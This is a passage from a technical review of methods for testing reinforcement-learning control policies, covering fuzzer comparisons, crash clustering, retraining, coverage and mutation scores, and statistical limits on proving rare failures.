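| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

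MDPFuzz found the most failures on average on every task, but its lead over random testing is clear only on BipedalWalker. On MountainCar the lead is 2 percent, which is within the normal variation between runs. On CARLA, MDPFuzz averaged 134 more crashes than random testing, but its count had a standard deviation of about 160 crashes, or 55 percent, so with only five runs the lead could be luck.

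The best fuzzer in the comparison was an updated version of MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues chose it because of the replication, and they credit its success to light, fast guidance. It appears to be the version that Mazouni and colleagues made by removing the familiarity estimate, MDPFuzz's main feature.

MDPFuzz beat most of the other fuzzers because it was faster. Speed doesn't explain its lead over random testing, which ran more tests on all three tasks. On BipedalWalker, random testing completed about 445,000 tests and MDPFuzz 359,000, but MDPFuzz still won because a larger share of its tests ended in a crash.

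The best choice therefore depends on how long an episode takes. QDFuzz had the highest crash share on BipedalWalker, but it completed only 132,000 tests because it took so long to choose them. Random testing needed about a tenth of a second per test on that task. If each episode had taken a minute, the time spent choosing tests would hardly have mattered, and QDFuzz would probably have come first. On CARLA, where a random test took about 18 seconds, every method completed between 1,900 and 2,400 tests, and random testing fell to fourth place. Detailed simulators of city traffic or a national grid are likely to be slow too, so the CARLA column is probably the better guide for them.

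### Thousands of crashes, a few kinds

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path to the crash differs. They reason that a car can hit the same obstacle from two nearby positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudging the distance and reacting too slowly. That is possible, but their definition also allows a fuzzer to count the same flaw twice by shifting the start by a millimetre.

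To measure variety, they borrowed a method from Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, which groups similar crashes into clusters. A computer can group them by the policy's path to the crash (behaviour) or by the starting conditions:

| Method | BipedalWalker: behaviour | BipedalWalker: starting conditions | CARLA: behaviour | CARLA: starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
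| Random testing | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| QDFuzz | 16.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found 291 crashes, which fell into two clusters of behaviour, while random testing found 157, which fell into about six. An engineer who wanted to know the different ways this policy can crash would have learned more from random testing.

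In the table for BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz scores 8.0 for the diversity of its starting conditions and 2.0 for the diversity of behaviour, the lowest behaviour score of any method. By these figures, it found many different starting conditions that led to much the same fall. The text, however, gives the 8 as its behaviour score and ranks it highest, and the abstract states that SeqDivFuzz excels at uncovering diverse crash behaviours.

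The cluster counts are also rough. The procedure adds a cluster only if doing so improves the fit score by at least 20 percent, and that score is undefined for a single cluster. The lowest possible count is therefore two, which could mean two kinds of crash, one kind, or no clear groups. When Kang and colleagues looked at examples from two BipedalWalker clusters, the robot fell forwards in one and backwards in the other, so the clusters do seem to reflect real differences.

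Bartlett and colleagues showed that a search can find more failures but less variety among them. They modified Indago to search for tests that were likely to fail and different from earlier ones. On a parking task, the original Indago found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 clusters, and the modified version found 10 failures in 7 clusters.

### Crashes that no policy could avoid

A fuzzer can inflate its score by creating situations that no policy could handle. Kang and colleagues guard against this with differential testing, which counts a crash only if a second, more reliable policy succeeds from the same starting conditions.

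But the check also discards avoidable crashes if both policies make the same mistake. Two policies trained in the same simulator may share its errors. If neither has learned to handle a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, both will hit the pedestrian, and the fuzzer's report will omit what may be the most important failure. In CARLA, the second policy failed from 2.5 percent of random starts, and it would presumably fail more often from the difficult ones that fuzzers choose. Kang and colleagues do not report how many crashes the check removed.

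The check can also accept crashes that were mostly bad luck. Mazouni and colleagues could not fully control the randomness in CARLA, where other cars choose their direction at junctions randomly, so the second policy may succeed only because a car turned the other way. Repeating both runs several times would reduce this problem but take several times as much computing time.

Indago doesn't need a second policy because it restricts what the search may change. In its parking task, the target space must be empty and the car must start within a set distance of the parking area. These rules take little computation to check, but they guarantee a solvable task only if the designers thought of everything that could make it impossible. A tester could combine the approaches by listing separately the crashes that occur under both policies and having an engineer examine a sample of them.

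### Retraining on the crashes

Finding failures is more valuable if developers can use them to improve the policy. Kang and colleagues tried this on BipedalWalker by retraining the policy on a mixture of ordinary experience and crashes found by one method, with crashes weighted ten times as heavily. They then ran the searches again for 12 hours. They also tested each retrained policy from 1,000 starts chosen at random rather than by the fuzzers. The original policy failed from 1.6 percent of those starts.

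| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method, before and after | Crashes found by MDPFuzz afterwards (8,952 before) | Failures from random starts (1.6% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | 6,763 | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | 7,203 | 1.3% |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | 11,702 | 1.9% |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | 10,323 | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 11,291 | 1.7% |
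| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | 8,353 | 1.6% |

Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes gave the 41.5 percent improvement that the paper highlights. But MDPFuzz found 31 percent more crashes in the retrained policy, and the failure rate from random starts rose slightly. A developer who repeated only the QDFuzz search would have concluded that the policy was much safer.

The number of crashes QDFuzz found before retraining is also hard to interpret. It found 2,418 here, but in the main comparison it found 7,330 in 12 hours on BipedalWalker, about three times as many. If its count can differ that much between experiments, the 41.5 percent fall after retraining may be partly due to the set-up.

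According to the text, crashes from G-Model, CureFuzz and random testing may make the policy worse overall. But in the table, G-Model's crashes lowered the failure rate from random starts, and QDFuzz's raised it. Most of these changes are too small to mean much, since 0.3 percentage points is three episodes out of 1,000.

The regression figures are more informative because they suggest that retraining replaced many of the old failures with new ones. The policy originally failed from 16 of the 1,000 starts. After retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes, it failed from 13, including nine it had previously handled, so it had apparently fixed 12 of the original failures and gained nine. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, it fixed about 12 and gained 15.

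SeqDivFuzz's crashes were the only ones that helped against all six methods. The improvements ranged from 2.0 to 79.5 percent, although the minimum is given as 17.5 percent in the text. But this policy's failure rate from random starts did not change.

CureFuzz's results may reflect a limit in the tool. In the main comparison, it found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every run, the same as the number of starting states it received, and it ran out of states to explore within eight hours. After retraining, it found between 785 and 804 crashes whichever method had supplied the training data, while random testing found between 3,629 and 6,502. A count that barely changes when the policy does cannot show whether a repair worked. He, Yang and colleagues reported 73 percent fewer faults after repair, but that figure also comes from rerunning CureFuzz on the repaired policies.

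The crashes also helped train a monitor, a classifier that predicts during an episode whether it will end in a crash. Monitors trained on one method's crashes classified those from other methods with 93 to 100 percent accuracy. However, each crash example covered the last 25 steps before the fall, about half a second in this simulator. The robot may already be toppling by then, so high accuracy doesn't show that the monitor could predict a fall early enough to prevent it.

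### Applying the searches to traffic, drones and grids

None of the three environments in the 2026 comparison involves traffic control, drones or power grids. In CARLA, the policy drives one car in traffic and doesn't control the signals.

The closest example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In the MDPFuzz replication, the simpler fuzzer found 175 percent more failures on this task than full MDPFuzz, although its results varied widely between runs. Each method seemed to find some failures that the others missed. The tested network had learned from examples labelled with the correct action, so this is not evidence about reinforcement learning, but a fuzzer tests both kinds of network in the same way.

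Engineers using a fuzzer in any of the three sectors would have to decide what it may alter and within what limits. For the simulated delivery drone, it could vary the wind and the position of the trees. It might well try wind speeds between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, the untested range in which the policy began to fail. For a junction, it could vary the traffic on each approach and switch off a camera. On a grid, it could vary demand and disconnect lines. In each case, the fuzzer should run the policy together with its guards.

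These sectors also offer better measures for guiding a search for failures than the reward in CartPole. A power line at 97 percent of its limit is closer to failure than one at 80 percent, even if both episodes end well. A drone's distance from the nearest tree and the longest wait at a junction also show how close an episode came to failure. A fuzzer could keep the tests with the smallest safety margins, regardless of the reward the policy earned, but its designers would still have to choose which margins to measure.

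## Measuring whether a test suite is sufficient

A 12-hour search may find few failures because the policy is good or because the search is weak. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, MDPFuzz found more than 100 times as many crashes by the two-legged robot as SeqDivFuzz did, so a team using only SeqDivFuzz would have been far too confident in the policy.

A test adequacy criterion should help separate these explanations, because it measures the tests rather than the policy. Code coverage is no use for this, since a single input can run all of a network's code. Researchers have instead proposed counting the neurons or situations that the tests reach, or planting faults and counting how many the tests detect.

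### Coverage of neurons and states

Neuron coverage, which dates from 2017, replaces lines of code with the units of the network, called neurons. A neuron $n$ counts as covered if its output $o_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ for at least one input $x$ in the test suite $T$. If $N$ is the set of all neurons, then

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : o_n(x) > \theta \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

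A high coverage score is easy to get. If every input activated a random half of the speed sign's 128 middle units, ten inputs would cover 99.9 percent of them. Real inputs resemble one another, so reaching that level would take more than ten. But a policy receives a new input at every step, so one long episode can supply thousands.

State coverage counts situations instead. Suppose a car is closing in on a truck, and a tester divides the gap and the closing speed into three bins each. This grid shows which of the nine cells the policy visited in training and which it visited in the tests:

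| Gap | Closing at 0–10 mph | Closing at 10–20 mph | Closing at 20–30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–150 feet | Both | Both | Both |
| 50–100 feet | Both | Both | Training only |
| Under 50 feet | Training only | Tests only | Neither |

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, catalogue several ways to turn such a record into a score. Let $C$ be all the cells, $C_T$ those that the tests visited, and $C_R$ those that training visited. The boundary $D_k$ contains the cells outside $C_R$ that lie at most $k$ steps from it. *DeepCruiser* (2018) gives the second and third of these formulas, for networks with memory:

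$$\text{state coverage} = \frac{|C_T|}{|C|} \qquad \text{trained-state coverage} = \frac{|C_T \cap C_R|}{|C_R|} \qquad \text{state boundary coverage} = \frac{|C_T \cap D_k|}{|D_k|}$$

In the example, state coverage is 6/9, or 67 percent, and trained-state coverage is 5/7, or 71 percent. Two cells lie one step outside the training region, and the tests reached one of them, so state boundary coverage is 50 percent.

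State-action coverage counts pairs of a cell and an action. With two actions, brake and hold speed, there are 18 pairs. If the policy took both actions in two of the six tested cells and one action in the others, the score is 8/18, or 44 percent. A score of 100 percent may be impossible, because a policy that always brakes in some cell never produces that cell's other pair. Testers can force the missing actions, as in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, but covering every sequence of ten steps with five actions would take 9.8 million tests for each boundary state.

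A tester could also count the bins of each variable separately. The suite would then score 100 percent, because it includes all three gaps and all three closing speeds. But it never tests a short gap with a high closing speed, so if the policy brakes too late in that case, the suite misses the fault.

A test suite that covers every combination of a given number of variables can still miss faults that depend on more variables. Suppose the tester adds a third variable, whether the road is wet or dry. Nine well-chosen states cover all 21 pairs of values but only half of the 18 possible triples. A fault that needs a short gap, a high closing speed and a wet road could be in the untested half. Even a covered cell can contain a fault that the test misses, since a test at 45 feet and 11 mph covers the same cell as a crash at 20 feet and 19 mph.

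Changing the size of the cells changes the score even when the tests stay the same. Suppose the suite recorded 300 distinct states. With a single cell, state coverage is 100 percent. With nine cells it is 67 percent, and with 900 it is at most 33 percent. A contract that required 90 percent state coverage would therefore also need to specify the cells.

*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) measures coverage by projecting the states onto a plane and counting the occupied squares of a grid. The user chooses the size of the squares but does not have to choose bins for every variable. The grid extends only as far as the recorded states, so unvisited regions beyond it do not lower the score. Kusari then started CartPole episodes from a mixture of unexplored states and variations on the most successful ones. Over 50 runs, this raised coverage by 19.5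 percent and reward by 42.3 percent after 1,000 training episodes. The results support varying the starting states in training, but Kusari did not test whether suites with higher coverage find more failures.

### Whether neuron coverage tracks fault detection

Most of the evidence on neuron coverage comes from image classifiers, and much of it is unfavourable. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which raising neuron coverage tended to produce less natural inputs and could coincide with worse fault detection. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and list the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. The closest evidence on policies is the replication by Mazouni and colleagues, in which MDPFuzz did better without its coverage guidance.

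Kim and colleagues criticize neural coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure designed to fix the weaknesses of earlier ones. NLC has no threshold. For a single neuron it is the variance of the outputs, and for a layer it also includes how the neurons vary together. NLC fails three requirements that Kim and colleagues argue every coverage criterion must meet: it must never fall when someone adds a test, must not depend on the order of the tests, and must have a known maximum so that testers can measure their progress.

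If a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though no test was removed. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests count, but 100 if they come last, because they are ignored. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real image sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest.

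The reviewers also tried two sets of images on 101 deliberately faulty classifiers. NLC's designers had assumed that ordinary test images were a stronger suite than slightly altered ones that left the classifier's answers unchanged. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty classifiers and the altered images 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but it undermines the assumed ranking. Some of the reviewers have developed competing measures, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

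State coverage with fixed cells meets all three requirements, so it is a better-behaved measure than NLC, although the choice of cells is still arbitrary.

### Planting faults in a policy

Mutation testing checks more directly whether a suite would reveal a fault, because the tester plants one and sees whether the tests detect it. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) presents RLMutation, a tool that plants 11 types of fault. Some alter the reward, for example by adding noise. Others corrupt the training data by pairing an action with the wrong next state, introduce coding errors such as failing to record the end of an episode, or change the network's design.

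All of these faults act during training, so the tester has to retrain the policy. Training results also vary by chance, so each faulty version is a random sample from the policies that the faulty training process could produce. A single comparison therefore cannot show whether the fault or chance caused a difference.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, handle this with repeated training and a statistical test:

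1. Train ten original policies and ten with the fault, in pairs that share the same random seed.
2. Run both policies in each pair on the test suite and count their failures.
3. Apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies had the same failure rate. If it is below 5 percent and the faulty policy failed more often, the suite has detected the fault in that pair.
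4. Drop every pair in which the original failed more often than the faulty version.
5. Divide the number of detections by the number of remaining pairs.

With $n$ pairs, of which $w$ are dropped and $d$ are detections, the detection rate is

$$K = \frac{d}{n - w}$$

The suite detects the fault overall if $K$ is at least 0.5. The mutation score averages $K$ over the settings of each fault type, then over the types. Beforehand, the method removes faults that even replaying the training episodes cannot reveal, and faults so severe that the policy fails from more than 90 percent of the starts it used to handle.

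Suppose an engineer cuts the highway car's training short. In one pair, the original collides in 4 of 100 tests and the undertrained version in 16. Fisher's test gives a probability of 0.008, so the suite detects the fault. With 50 tests and the same failure rates, the counts would be 2 and 8. The probability would then be 0.09, and the suite would miss the fault. Suppose also that the original is worse in one of the ten pairs and the suite detects the fault in five of the other nine. The detection rate is 5/9, or 56 percent, which is just enough. If another fault's detection rate is 80 percent, the mutation score for the two faults is 68 percent.

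Dropping pairs can make a harmless change look like a fault. Suppose training is so erratic that policies trained in the same way often differ significantly. In four of ten pairs the changed policy fails more often, in four the original does, and in two they are equal. The rule drops the four pairs in which the original fails more often and counts four detections among the remaining six, or 67 percent. Another statistical method gave Thomas and colleagues the same verdict 88 percent of the time, but that comparison does not test for this problem. A better check would apply the whole procedure to pairs of healthy policies trained with different seeds, which should almost never produce a detection.

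Tambon and colleagues had already shown that a mutation score depends heavily on the rule for deciding whether a fault has been detected. They trained 20 policies for each setting on CartPole and LunarLander and applied three rules. For CartPole policies trained with the A2C algorithm, comparing average rewards pair by pair detected 7 of 12 faults, a statistical test on the rewards of healthy and faulty policies detected 10, and a version that also allowed for normal differences among healthy policies detected all 12. The test environment was the same each time, so a mutation score is hard to interpret unless the team also reports its rule and the number of tests.

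### Scores for weak and strong suites

Thomas and colleagues checked whether the mutation score can distinguish a weak suite from a strong one. For the weak suite, they generated 200 random starting configurations and kept the 50 that the original policy handled most comfortably. For the strong suite, they trained a network to predict failures and used it to pick 100 difficult configurations. The scores below are averages over the types of fault, and the second term in each row is the training algorithm:

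| Task | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid robot, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid robot, TQC | 5% | 10% |

The strong suite scored higher in every row. The faults in RLMutation separated the suites much less clearly. On CartPole, both suites detected about 90 percent of them. On LunarLander with DQN, the weak suite detected all of them and the strong suite detected 82 percent. Many of these faults are too easy to detect. In Tambon and colleagues' own experiments, every test environment they generated exposed six of the faults, including a wrong formula for the training error.

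However, the comparison in the table favours the strong suite in two ways. It had twice as many tests, and in the highway example doubling the tests was enough to turn a miss into a detection. Thomas and colleagues also trained a separate failure predictor for each faulty version, so the strong suite was designed to expose the same faults it had to detect. A team testing a real policy does not know its faults in advance. The experiment shows that the score can separate a deliberately easy suite from one built against the planted faults, which is much easier than ranking two ordinary suites.

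The humanoid results also make a universal pass mark look unrealistic. A rule requiring a 90 percent mutation score would reject seven of the eight strong suites. On the humanoid task, it would be unclear whether the suites were poor or the planted faults hardly mattered.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The studies cited in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found that, for ordinary software, the mutation score is a useful proxy for how well a test suite detects real faults. The same holds for reinforcement learning policies only if the planted faults behave like the ones developers make.

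μPRL has a reasonable claim to this. Its developers went through 2,787 posts and code changes from GitHub and question-and-answer sites, sorted the problems they found into 48 types of fault, and derived 15 kinds of mutation from them. The tool implements eight. They include a badly chosen discount factor, too little training and too little exploration.

But a fault appears in such posts only if a developer noticed it. Faults that remain unnoticed in a finished policy matter most for deployment, and they are probably rarer in this sample. Of the eight implemented mutations, only the discount factor concerns the reward, and none changes which outcomes the agent is rewarded or penalized for, so none reproduces the highway car's incentive to crash. A team could add its own mutation by deleting the collision penalty, retraining, and checking whether its suite detects the fault.

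Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, propose a way to measure realism. For each test $t$, they estimate the probability that it exposes the planted fault, $p_m(t)$, and the probability that it exposes a known real fault, $p_f(t)$, over several retrainings. The realism of the planted fault is

$$\frac{\sum_t \min\{p_m(t),\, p_f(t)\}}{\sum_t \max\{p_m(t),\, p_f(t)\}}$$

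If three tests expose the planted fault with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the realism is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. A value of 1 means that each test is equally likely to expose either fault. Ahmed and Makedonski applied this measure to networks that learn from labelled examples. It should transfer to policies if somebody does the hard part of collecting a set of real faults to compare with.

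The method could also reduce the time testing takes. Ahmed and Makedonski cite an experiment that took over 123 hours for one small image classifier. Choosing faults that are both realistic and hard to detect cut the number of faulty versions by up to 55.6 percent, while preserving typical levels of both qualities.

Four of μPRL's mutations apply to a typical algorithm such as PPO. With five settings for each mutation and ten retrainings per setting, a team would need to train 200 faulty policies, plus ten originals. The Interstate 24 policy takes 12.5 hours to train. At that rate, training all 210 would take about 109 days on one desktop, or just over two days on 50. That is a lot of computing for a university group but a modest amount for a system that sets speed limits on a busy interstate.

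### Tests that many policies fail

A suite built to defeat one policy may be of little use against the next. Betten and colleagues address this by choosing tests that several different policies fail. If $m$ policies attempt test $x$, its difficulty is

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail } x}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

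With 15 policies, a test that 12 of them fail scores 0.8, while one that all 15 fail scores 0. To keep the tests varied, the method sorts them into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are at the start, then keeps the hardest test in each cell.

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games. They chose tests with 15 of the best and then tried the tests on 20 other policies of similar strength. The candidate tests in this table came from an MDPFuzz search against a single policy:

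| Game | Failure rate of the 20 policies on tests that one policy failed | Increase when 15 policies choose the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | about 5 points |
| Breakout | 24% | about 17 points |
| Seaquest | 50% | about 11 points |
| Space Invaders | 88% | about 6 points |

In Breakout, tests that made one policy fail made fewer than a quarter of equally good policies fail. A developer who retrained the policy and reran the old tests would therefore see most failures disappear even if the new policy was no better. This is a strong reason to use reusable tests when a system goes through many versions, as the one on Interstate 24 has.

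Using more policies makes the tests harder, but each addition helps less. The maximum difficulty is 0.5 with two policies, 0.8 with five and 0.93 with 15, while the amount of simulation grows in proportion to the number of policies. The grid also matters. When Betten and colleagues kept the 2,500 hardest tests for Asterix instead of using the grid, one policy accounted for 91 percent of passes, so the suite mostly contained tests that suited that policy. In Space Invaders, tests from the grid led to an average of about 31 distinct observations each, compared with about two for the hardest tests.

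Like differential testing, the method misses weaknesses that all the policies share, because it discards any test they all fail. Shared weaknesses are likely, since the policies all learned the same game with the same algorithm. In Space Invaders, about 60 percent of the MDPFuzz failures were tests that none of the selecting policies could pass. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these were impossible, but an engineer would want to check a sample before discarding them. Including a conventional controller among the selecting policies would also help, since it would probably fail different tests.

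The experiment also counted a failure only if the game ended within the first ten steps. Tests like this are better at catching immediate dangers, such as a truck just ahead, than slow mistakes, like a queue that grows for half an hour. A suite is safe to reuse only if developers do not train on it, as the retraining experiment by He and colleagues showed.

### When to stop testing

Coverage and mutation scores rate a suite that already exists. During a test campaign, a team also has to decide whether another thousand runs are worthwhile. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a stopping rule for driving simulators built on world models, which are neural networks that generate a road scene and change it in response to the car. Testing may stop when three quantities are small:

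$$\Delta C < \epsilon_c \qquad \Delta F < \epsilon_f \qquad \text{width}(\hat{p}) < \epsilon_p$$

$\Delta C$ is the coverage gained over a recent window of runs, and $\Delta F$ is the number of new kinds of failure in that window. $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of failure, and its width is the width of its uncertainty interval. The team sets the three limits. Every required condition must also be tested, and the share of artefacts (events caused by simulator errors) must stay low.

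Most of the dangerous-looking events in a test campaign can be simulator artefacts. Of 1,219 such events that Cui and colleagues took from one simulator, 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop where the road map had a gap. When they selected 100 events for coverage alone, 58 were artefacts and only 17 were real failures. Their own method selected 99 real failures and no artefacts, but this is less impressive than it looks because the selection formula subtracts points for artefacts that the researchers have already identified.

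The simulator may also fail to produce what the tester requested. In a trial with two driving systems and six weather and traffic conditions, 97 percent of the five-second runs were complete, but only 72 percent of the 7.5-second runs were. A team that counted every requested run as tested would have overstated its coverage.

In a demonstration of the rule, testing stopped after 66 runs, compared with 109 when the selection considered only coverage. The description of this demonstration mentions coverage, new kinds of failure and artefacts, but not the width of the failure estimate. Meeting the condition on that width would probably have required many more runs. Even if 66 random runs produced no failures, a 95 percent interval would extend from 0 to 5.4 percent, and narrowing it to one percentage point would take about 370 runs without a failure. The 66 runs were also not random, because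 the method selects more risky ones, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the car would fail in normal traffic. A team would need a separate random sample to estimate that.

The count of new failures depends on people agreeing about which crashes are duplicates, meaning crashes of the same kind. In an audit of 141 events, two sets of labels matched exactly for 41 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. The labels matched fully on artefacts, and most of the disagreement was about duplicates.

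A more basic problem is that a weak search also stops finding new failures, even when many remain. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, CureFuzz levelled off at 1,000 crashes by the walking robot, while MDPFuzz found nearly 12 times as many. The list of required conditions offers some protection if its writers think of the conditions the search misses.

### Choosing a measure

A team with a limited budget would have to weigh the measures against one another:

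| Measure | Main cost | Effect of how states are divided | Evidence of a link to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Very low | None, but the threshold matters | Weak or negative, from image classifiers |
| State coverage | Low | Decides the score | Not shown in Kusari's experiments |
| Mutation score | Hundreds of training runs | None | Detects planted faults in simulation |
| Reusable tests | Several extra policies | Affects the variety of tests | Defeats similar policies in simulation |
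| WM-Cov stopping rule | Labelling every run | Affects when testing stops | Demonstrated on simulated events only |

Mutation testing seems the best way to measure a finished suite, because it uses actual faulty policies and does not depend on dividing states into a grid. State coverage is still worth recording because it takes little work and an empty cell shows engineers what to test next. In the truck example, knowing that nobody has tested a short gap at a high closing speed is more useful than the 67 percent figure. Neuron coverage gives less guidance, since an engineer cannot tell which traffic situation would activate a given neuron.

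None of the evidence in the table comes from deployed policies. A road authority could collect such evidence by scoring the suite for each software release before launch, then recording missed warnings on the road. The Interstate 24 team already has the cameras for this. Its 16 releases up to December 2024 would give only a rough correlation between scores and missed warnings, and changes in traffic would make it less reliable, but it would still be an improvement on the current evidence for these measures.

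## Estimating rare failures and proving their absence

An operator deciding whether to install a policy needs to know how often it will fail and how good its tests are. For a safety-critical system, the acceptable failure rate may be one episode in a million or lower. Testers can estimate the failure rate from many runs, or prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen.

### What a clean record supports

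Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and each test episode is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. The probability that $n$ episodes all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

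Three hundred episodes without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 percent. Supporting a claim of at most one in a million takes three million episodes with no failures, about 4.7 million with one, or 6.3 million with two.

Whether this is practical depends on episode length. Three million ten-second runs of the highway car add up to 347 days of driving, which a large computer cluster could simulate in hours. For a grid policy with month-long episodes, the same number of runs adds up to 250,000 years of operation.

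The calculation also assumes that the team tests one fixed policy. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the team retrains the policy after every failed test and repeats the test, and the new versions are no better, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of the first 14 versions passes.

### Dependent episodes and the wrong conditions

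A large set of test episodes often contains far fewer independent trials. Suppose a tester produces three million traffic episodes by varying each of 1,000 recorded days 3,000 times. If failure depends mainly on the day, there are only about 1,000 independent trials, and a test without failures supports an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate instead of one in a million. The 70 million decisions on Interstate 24 have the same weakness. If the policy's failures occur on unusual days, such as days with ice storms, a year without failures provides at most 365 independent trials and is compatible with a true rate of about three bad days a year.

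Tests also have to include each condition as often as it occurs in use. In the simulated forest delivery, the drone failed to pass a tree in 45 percent of runs at a wind speed of 9 metres per second and in none of the runs in light wind. If one test flight in 1,000 has the stronger wind, the expected failure rate is 0.045 percent. On a coast where one flight in ten has that wind, the rate for the same policy is 4.5 percent, a hundred times higher. More test flights with the same mix of winds would make the 0.045 percent estimate more precise but no closer to the rate on the coast.

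Simulated tests without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. Engineers need separate evidence, such as trials on real roads or aircraft, to apply that bound elsewhere.

### The classic results on very reliable software

Software engineers met these limits long before anyone deployed learned policies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the best-known target of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight for systems on civil aircraft. Even at that rate, they calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

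In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate the testing time for a similar target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. The average time to a failure is then about $10^{10}$ hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

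Finding and fixing faults during testing still takes a long time. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system during testing. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failures. This is a bigger problem for a learned policy, because retraining can change every weight.

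Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. By their formula, a system that makes one decision an hour needs 32 years of testing to meet the same target if each test takes a tenth of a second. A grid policy that acts every five minutes would need 380 years on one computer, or less than five months on 1,000. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could usually afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system, but copies of a simulated grid cost far less.

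This makes the computation feasible, but two problems remain. The formula treats each decision as a separate trial, which suits a policy that corrects isolated voltage snapshots better than one whose switching actions build up over a day. The simulator would also have to be accurate about events that occur in one mission out of a billion, and nobody has enough data to check that.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no method existed for validating such extreme reliability in complex software, even when engineers combined test results with other evidence. Numbers are still useful for less demanding targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Showing that a policy fails no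 more than once in 10,000 episodes takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which is practical for many policies.

### Directing tests with a failure predictor

Random testing spends most of its runs on situations that the policy handles easily. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a study from the AI company DeepMind, describes a method that learns from earlier failures to focus on difficult situations and still estimates the overall failure rate. Failure searches such as Indago also learn from earlier failures, but they don't estimate a rate.

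Uesato and colleagues tested a policy that drives a simulated car and one that keeps a simulated humanoid robot standing. A typical humanoid policy fell in one episode out of 110,000. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so testing the finished policy for as many episodes would produce about three failures, too few to learn a pattern from. The researchers therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker. They trained a second network, the failure predictor $f(x)$, to estimate the probability of failure from a starting condition $x$, given how far training had progressed and how randomly the policy was exploring.

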